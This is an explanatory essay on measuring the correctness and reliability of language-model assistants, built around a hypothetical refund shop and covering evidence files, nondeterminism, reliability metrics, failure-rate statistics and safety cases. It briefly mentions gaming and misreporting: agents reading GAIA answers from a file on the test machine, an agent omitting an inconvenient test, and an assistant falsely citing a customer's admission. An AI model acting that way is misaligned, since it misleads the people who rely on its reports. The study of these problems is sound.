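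No single correction works if the grader's errors differ between assistants. Suppose a rival assistant is right 88% of the time, but the grader is biased toward its style and fails only 2% of its good outputs, while still passing 20% of its bad ones. The rival's reported rate is 88.6%, so it looks better than the assistant that is right 90% of the time.

### Evidence files

Some requirements depend on a judgment that no test can settle. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Niko Matsakis, one of the main designers of the programming language Rust, gives the example of a warning that has to appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominent". Matsakis lets an AI agent make the judgment but has it write an evidence file that lists the inputs it relied on, such as the code that displays the form, and explains its reasoning.

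Whenever someone changes the program, ordinary software checks that the evidence files exist and that the inputs they list are still accurate, but nothing checks the reasoning. If a developer makes the warning smaller, the form's code no longer matches the evidence file, and the check fails until an agent looks at the form again.

Matsakis built a small tool called Habeas Codicem to try this out. Developers write requirements into a project's documentation and label the functions and tests that belong to each one. An evidence file must include everything with the relevant label, so an agent can't simply leave out an inconvenient test. The tool also instructs agents to ask a person before editing a requirement.

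Other agents can re-examine the reasoning later, even if the inputs haven't changed. Matsakis expects this to act as a "correctness ratchet", gradually bringing the software closer to what people asked for. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding a mistake, one mistake in eight would survive three reviews. But reviewers that use similar models may all miss the same mistakes. A reviewer can also replace a sound judgment with a bad one, whereas a ratchet moves only forward. Matsakis describes the technique as something he has been tinkering with and gives no error rates.

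The refund shop could adapt the method to individual decisions. Whenever the assistant refused a refund, it would record the words it relied on from the customer's email, the delivery date and the relevant line of the policy. Ordinary software could confirm that the email contains those words, that the date matches the order record and that the policy hasn't changed. This would catch an assistant that falsely claimed the customer had admitted dropping the blender, but not one that ignored a second email with a photograph of the fault, unless the shop required the assistant to record every message from the customer. The check also wouldn't settle whether "sort of stopped" means faulty, but an employee handling an appeal could see which words the assistant had relied on.

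## Is variation between runs itself a fault?

An oracle usually checks one output at a time. If the refund shop runs its assistant twice on the same email, it may get two different replies, and the grader may pass both. Engineers disagree about whether the difference is still a fault.

### Repeatability and variety

Safety-critical engineering treats variation as a liability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that flight software and reactor protection systems have to respond the same way every time, because a good average is little help to someone who can't predict the next result. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If those answers went to different customers with the same claim, the company could lose its reputation for fairness and might also lose a lawsuit.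 Variation also makes auditing harder, because reviewers have to check each new route an agent takes, even if it always reaches the right result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) goes further and calls reproducible behaviour "a correctness criterion in its own right".

The classical definition supports the view that variation between runs is not itself a fault. Dijkstra's maximum-finder is correct whichever of two equal values it points to, and the refund assistant does nothing wrong by writing "We've refunded your £40" on one run and "Your £40 is on its way" on the next. Some tasks call for variety. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be bad at its job. They let users of their metrics leave out any that don't suit the application.

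Too little variation can also be a fault. Some researchers use language models in place of human survey respondents, whose answers differ from person to person. *CogGym* (2026) compared the spread of models' repeated answers with the spread among human participants. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus only 10%. In one test in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to reworded questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. No single answer in such a survey is wrong. The requirement is that the distribution of the models' answers resemble that of people's, which a list of acceptable outputs for each question can't express.

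The refund shop has a similar problem with the customer who returned a coat on day 32 after a week in hospital. The policy doesn't cover this case, so the owner might accept either a refund or a polite refusal. But if the assistant pays one such customer and refuses another, the second has a fair complaint, even though each decision was acceptable by itself. The subset test misses this because it examines each output separately, and unequal treatment shows only when outputs are compared. The shop could use the function π that Mandl and colleagues propose to require the same decision, amount and reason for the same case while leaving the wording free. Different wording would then be harmless, but different decisions would be a fault even if neither broke the policy.

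### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If the model gives token i a score of zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is proportional to e^(zᵢ/T). Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software always takes that token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that cloud models varied between runs even at temperature zero.

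Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why a language model's output can vary between runs. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model does many additions for every token, so a different order can slightly change its scores for possible next tokens.

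According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause of this variation is the changing load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The scores for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. The server gives the same results for the same set of requests, but no single user can see or control the whole set. Many engineers blamed the graphics processor (GPU), because its cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces results that are identical to the last bit.

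A tiny change in the scores can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. The company gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so that difference isn't an error.

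Other differences can affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, small rounding differences near the start of a response can lead to different chains of thought and change accuracy. Changing the number or version of GPUs can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

To remove the variation, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The new operations were slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. Two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language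 models. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, so a model can sample at a higher temperature and still give the same output to a repeated request.

Anyone who runs their own model can therefore make its outputs repeatable with moderate overhead. The refund shop rents its model, so it can do this only if its supplier offers the option, and even then the outputs may change when the supplier updates the model, software or hardware.

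### What a fixed seed doesn't fix

Making an agent's answers repeatable doesn't make them correct. The two agents from the discussion of failure rates both succeed on 90% of attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always fails on the same ten tasks, while agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task. If an engineer fixes agent B's seed, it will be as repeatable as agent A, but it will still fail on about ten tasks, and they will be the same ones every time. Those tasks are arbitrary, so staff still can't pick out a kind of email to handle themselves. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses can also no longer get a different answer by sending the same email again.

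A fixed seed also makes output repeatable only for identical inputs. Two customers with the same faulty blender will rarely write the same email, and the assistant could grant one request and refuse the other every time the shop runs them. To treat these customers equally, the assistant needs to make the same decision however the request is worded, which the shop can test with paraphrases.

Repeatability is still useful for finding bugs, because an engineer who can reproduce a wrong refusal can study how it happened. For an appeal, though, the shop mostly needs to know what the assistant received and what it did, and a stored record is enough for that.

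### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics. Each is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
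|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change, relative to normal |
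| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence ratings than failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
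| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. The protocol calls for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allows it. GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

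In other runs, the test software made some tool calls time out or return errors, and it renamed data fields or changed the format of dates. After finishing a task, each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by charging the wrong amount.

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Agent A scores 1 because its p is 1 or 0 on every task. Agent B has p = 0.9 on every task, so it scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

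The chance that two runs of a task end differently is half the gap between the score and 1, because that chance is 2p(1 − p) and the score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). For agent B, the chance is 18%. A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, agent B would succeed every time on 59% of the tasks, and its average score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

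The formula treats constant failure as perfect consistency, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is any good. The group publishes its results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, whose pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give these scores on τ-bench:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 |

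Claude 3 Haiku failed about 80% of the time but was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5. The consistency scores are reported to three decimal places, which makes the differences between models look larger than they are. The scores fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five.

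An expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) shows the same problem. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Doubao was more repeatable, but Qwen was plainly more useful, at least to anyone who could recognise its good run.

### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. The tracker's summary page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA.

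Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for every model. The tracker's scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their use of time and computing power varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs differ more.

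*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a different pattern in four models. Claude was the most consistent and among the most accurate, while Llama was the least consistent and near the bottom on accuracy. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle whether better models are generally more consistent. In the four-model study, judging the models by one run per question changed their ranking 29.3% of the time, which is a good reason to run tests more than once.

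Most models scored close to 1 on robustness when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions affected them more. Most of the leading models still performed well on τ-bench after rewording, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different web search.

Scores near 1 on the tool-failure test are little evidence of how an agent would cope with a tool that often breaks. According to the published pseudocode, the test software triggers a fault on 20% of calls but then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore receives an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

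Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to anyone who wants to check only the doubtful cases. If the refund assistant rated every decision at 90% confidence and got 90% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help staff decide which emails to read.

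Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were minor or moderate. On τ-bench, the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

The study has several limitations, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. It covers only two benchmarks and runs each with only one agent program. It uses a model to judge safety, and other researchers might choose different metrics. Running the agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

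The final version corrects two problems in the preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its scores aren't comparable with the new ones. Agents could also get the GAIA answers from a file on the test machine or from copies online, and the group has blocked access to both.

### Would a more accurate model settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the problem would disappear at 100% accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Until agents reach it, they argue, two with the same accuracy can need quite different treatment, as agents A and B do.

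In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think that for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability stops being a separate concern only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They admit that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. But they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

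Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but their formula for outcome consistency gives the objection some support. An agent with average accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², so above 50% accuracy, the minimum score rises as accuracy does. The minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, which is agent B's score, and 0.96 at 99%.

In late November 2026 the tracker still covered only the paper's 15 models, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

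Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. Each of the five got at least one attempt right in every family, so their failures didn't come from a complete inability to do that kind of task.

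A stricter score is bound to be lower, because one wrong answer fails a whole family. The 85.8% also combines variation between attempts with variation between versions of a question, so it doesn't measure run-to-run variation alone. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text, so an assistant that only reads emails might do better. Even so, Kelly and colleagues give good evidence that a model can look almost perfect on single tries and still be unreliable on simple questions.

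## How low a failure rate can be shown before release?

A test of a few hundred questions is easily enough to expose a model that gets 4% of them wrong, but rarer failures are harder to find. If the refund assistant makes a serious mistake on one email in 10,000, it will probably get through a test of 1,000 emails without making any, which is the same result an assistant that never makes them would get. A shop that sets a limit on failures needs to know how large a test must be to show that the assistant meets it.

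### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose an assistant fails on each email with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n emails without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the shop needs a test that an assistant failing at that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so

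n ≈ 3/p

At two minutes per email and £15 an hour, the shop would need:

| Limit on failures | Emails with no failure | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours | £150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours | £1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | £15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 hours | £150,000 |

The shop receives 120,000 emails a year, so the last test would need two and a half years of email. The shop's written target allows mistakes of over £200 on at most 0.05% of emails, and showing that the software meets it takes 5,990 test emails without such a mistake.

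Requiring a test with no failures can also reject good assistants. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of emails meets a 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of handling 299 emails without a failure. The shop would do better to test 3,000 emails and accept up to 20 failures. This test gives the same 95% confidence, and the assistant would pass it about 92% of the time.

### One failure in a billion hours

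Aviation regulators expect no catastrophic failures in the working life of an aircraft type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of about one in a billion per hour. By the 3/p rule, showing this rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

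Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked with a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could reach the target failure rate by fixing bugs as they appeared. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Each bug would cause failures less often than the one before, so finding the last would take hundreds of thousands of years.

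Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a long run without failure. If that person starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even. Reaching even odds of a billion hours without failure takes a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. This figure is lower than 340,000 years because the requirement is less demanding.

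A system needs less testing if there are already good reasons to trust it, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual reasons are weak. Suppose a company's method has produced ten systems that all met their targets. If we knew nothing else about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will also meet its target is 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low for a flight control system. They argued that nobody could know they had ultra-reliable software until it had run for a very long time, not that such software is impossible.

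In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure rate that can be shown before release depends on the system and the evidence. They denied other writers' claims that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. By then, faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had become whether the simulation was realistic and whether the oracle judged the results correctly.

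### Different programs, same mistakes

Redundancy would help if programs failed independently. With three programs voting, each failing once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could test each program separately and calculate the combined failure rate from the results.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish independence for very reliable systems. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, but they fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

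Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

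Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and these students had checked for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might behave differently, and that voting could still be useful.

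*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found a similar result. Of the 69 programs the agents were asked to write, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Most of the failures came from one misunderstanding. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

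Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of the shop's emails are hard, and two assistants each get half of those wrong, at random, and everything else right. Each assistant is wrong on 1% of emails. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance that both are wrong, but the true figure is 0.5%, 50 times as high.

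Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern, since two accurate models may give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

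*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from separate research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. Still, a team that adds a second model to check the first should assume only as much benefit as it has measured.

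### What testing can reach today

The 3/p rule assumes that the test emails resemble real ones, that the test results are independent of each other, and that the component stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for a language model.

Customers will send kinds of emails that nobody thought to include in the test. Suppose one in 200 real emails has a photograph attached, none of the test emails did, and the assistant mishandles a fifth of emails with photographs. This adds one failure per 1,000 emails, no matter how many emails without photographs the assistant handled correctly in the test.

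Repeating a test can make it look larger than it is. If the shop runs 300 emails ten times each, it gets 3,000 results. But if the assistant always fails on the same emails, each email gives the same result all ten times, and the repeats add no information. A test with no failures can't show whether the assistant behaves this way, so the shop should count 300 trials and claim an upper limit of one in 100 on the failure rate.

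The shop also needs more clean results if the grading model misses some bad decisions. If it misses 20% of them, the shop needs 3,744 clean results instead of 2,995 to show that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

A model update can invalidate the evidence. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every six months, in which time the shop handles 60,000 emails. Even if employees judged every email and found no failures, they could show only that the failure rate was below one in 20,000, for a model the supplier was about to replace. The old emails are still useful, though, because the right decision on each one doesn't depend on the model. The shop can run the new model on them and use software to compare its decisions with the right ones, so people have to judge only the wording again.

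With employees as judges, a small company can therefore test for a failure limit between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and a large company can afford to test for one in 10,000. One in 100,000 is feasible only if software can judge the results and the company has hundreds of thousands of realistic inputs. Nobody can show a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s that told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

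### Arguing from the design

Airliners fly safely even though nobody has tested their software for 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers also examine how the software works, what could go wrong, and why the design prevents it. They recommend setting out these reasons in an assurance case, a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

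A short case for one of the refund shop's limits might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant makes mistakes of over £200 on at most 0.05% of emails |
| Argument | A mistake can't cost more than the purchase price, so only purchases above £200 matter. These account for 3% of emails. If the assistant fails on fewer than one in 60 of them, the claim is true |
| Evidence | A proof that the payment check caps every refund at the price; a year of order records; a test on 179 random emails about purchases above £200, with no wrong decisions |

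The argument reduces the test from 5,990 emails to 179. Its claims are also specific enough for critics to challenge. A critic might object, for instance, that expensive purchases could make up 6% of emails after Christmas, or that one email might cover several orders. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to look for such objections as part of the process.

Understanding a design can reduce the testing needed in another way. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident that a program has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that confidence, there is only a 50% chance of another n hours without failure.

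They argue that nobody can have this confidence in a learned component, because its developers shape its behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples and can't explain in detail how it works. They would therefore trust the component as little as possible and rely on simpler parts around it, such as runtime checks that enforce limits. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby go further and tell engineers to stop pursuing safe AI models and build systems that use AI safely instead.

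Suppose the assistant makes a bad decision on at most one email in 100, and a check misses at most one bad decision in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, at most one email in 100,000 ends in a bad decision. The shop could test the assistant on 299 emails and the check on 2,995 deliberately bad decisions, for a total of about 3,300 trials instead of 300,000.

But invented mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. To test the check on the assistant's own mistakes, the shop would have to collect 2,995 of them, which would again take about 300,000 emails at a rate of one mistake per 100 emails. The payment cap avoids this problem because anyone can read its few lines of code and see that an email's wording doesn't affect it, which isn't possible with a second language model that reads the same email.

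Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strongest where simple software can recognise a harmful result. They concede that a self-driving car can hardly check for other vehicles without AI, and that it is hard even to specify a correct result for tasks such as customer relations. For such decisions, the shop still depends on testing or people.

### Releasing in stages

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation helps to justify a larger one, so a system can be released without enough evidence to cover its whole lifetime. If a few aircraft will fly a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, engineers need confidence only for those hours. Given strong prior confidence in the design, 10,000 hours of testing is enough. The first year's record then helps to justify a second year with more aircraft. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk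 than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the risk is acceptable at every stage.

Without such confidence in its model, the shop must expand more slowly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if it has handled 3,000 emails without a serious mistake, it has a 90% chance of handling the next 333 without one. To keep those odds at every stage, the shop could add only a ninth as many emails each time as it had already handled. To grow faster, it has to make mistakes less serious, for example by starting with cheap purchases and keeping staff ready to take over.

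Monitoring can also make a system safer over time. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* models what happens when engineers find and fix faults in service. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, repairs considerably improve long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if some are imperfect. Aviation is well suited to this because airlines report incidents and regulators can ground a fleet.

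Language models are harder to repair than conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the models' defects as numerous and individually rare, and retraining a model to remove one defect can change its behaviour elsewhere. Conventional software can also have many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

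Developers of the most capable models have begun borrowing these methods. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

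In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different protections for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its own staff use the model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, it also has to guard against misuse by large numbers of people. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also uses monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents to assess risks.

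These measures address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Even an excellent safety case for a model would not show how often the refund shop's assistant misapplies the 30-day rule, because that also depends on the shop's emails, records and checks. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to focus on the deployed system and the setting where people use it, and model suppliers to give customers access to the evidence they need to build their own safety cases.

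## Who sets the acceptable error rate, and who answers for errors?

A test can show how often the refund assistant makes mistakes, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. Someone has to decide that under every account of correctness except the one based on proof. Fitness for purpose requires a view of what is good enough, a failure rate needs a maximum, and engineers who enforce limits must decide how many wrong decisions those limits may let through. The people who make these choices often bear only part of the harm from the errors they accept.

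### Who could choose the number

Suppose the assistant estimates how likely each claim is to be valid, and the shop decides how high the estimate must be before the assistant pays. Two settings might give these results for 10,000 emails:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong payments | 10 | 60 |
| All errors | 100 | 90 |
| Shop's loss at £40 per error | £400 | £2,400 |
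| Customers' loss at £40 per error | £3,600 | £1,200 |

The lenient setting makes fewer mistakes and costs £400 less in total. But the strict setting saves the shop £2,000, because customers bear the cost of wrong refusals. The shop would choose the lenient setting only if it expected to lose more than about £33 in future profit from each of the 60 extra customers the strict setting wrongly refuses. A 1% limit on all errors would permit either setting.

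The organisation that deploys a component knows the most about how it is used, but also has a conflict of interest. The model's developer has less reason to prefer one kind of error, but it sells the same model to shops, banks and clinics and cannot know how serious a mistake would be in each. It can usefully report how often the model fails on stated tests, but it is badly placed to say what error rate is acceptable.

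Users, such as the employees who work with the assistant, see individual outputs but may judge them by different standards. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, clinicians rated letters that a language model had drafted for cancer patients. Their willingness to recommend the tool varied widely, and the quality of the letters probably explains only part of the variation.

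The people affected by wrong refusals have the strongest claim to be heard about them. A customer whose refund is at stake has no reason to accept a mistake. But customers who don't yet know whether they will need a refund might accept a small error rate in return for quicker answers or lower prices. The shop would have to tell them the rate before asking whether they accept it.

The state can protect people who have no say in the shop's decision. It can also hold competitors to the same minimum, so that a careful shop doesn't lose business to a careless one. Aviation regulators do this with their target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but no regulator could set an error rate for every refund desk. It seems sensible for the state to set minimum standards where errors do serious harm, and for deploying organisations to choose their own error rates elsewhere. These organisations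 should publish separate limits for errors that cost them money and errors that cost their customers money.

### The choice of baseline

Whoever chooses the number also needs something to compare the component with. The usual baselines are a system that makes no errors, a competent person, and whatever the organisation uses at present. For the refund shop, they might look like this:

| Per 10,000 emails | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | All errors |
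|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful employee with enough time | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Present, overworked staff | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Assistant on the strict setting | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The assistant does worse than the perfect system and the careful employee, but makes only a third as many mistakes as the present staff. Whether that is an improvement depends on who is judging, since honest customers would get 90 wrong refusals from the assistant, compared with 50 from the staff. On the lenient setting, the assistant would make fewer errors of both kinds than the present staff.

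Zero errors is a reasonable demand for a rule that ordinary code can enforce, such as the cap on refunds, but even human staff couldn't meet it on every decision. A competent person is a more realistic standard, but a model can repeat one misunderstanding across thousands of emails, while a careless employee affects only the emails they handle. Comparing the assistant with the present system is the best way to decide whether to switch today, because that is the alternative. But the worse the shop's staff perform, the more mistakes this standard allows the assistant to make.

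How serious a model's errors look depends on whether the baseline is perfection or human performance. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model-drafted hospital notes, which found six omissions and one invented item. The auditors then checked the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the six cases with omissions. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item as the model. Compared with the physicians' notes, the model's omissions look ordinary. But the auditors checked only items the model had missed, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the physicians omitted more overall.

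### What standards and the AI Act require

International standards already treat correctness as a matter of degree. In standard 25059, a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC (2023) define functional correctness as the "degree to which a product or system provides the correct results" with the needed precision. They took this definition unchanged from a 2011 standard for software in general. They added a note that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances, and explained that "a certain error rate is expected". ISO/IEC call for careful measurement but set no acceptable error rate. A draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, keeps the definition and the note.

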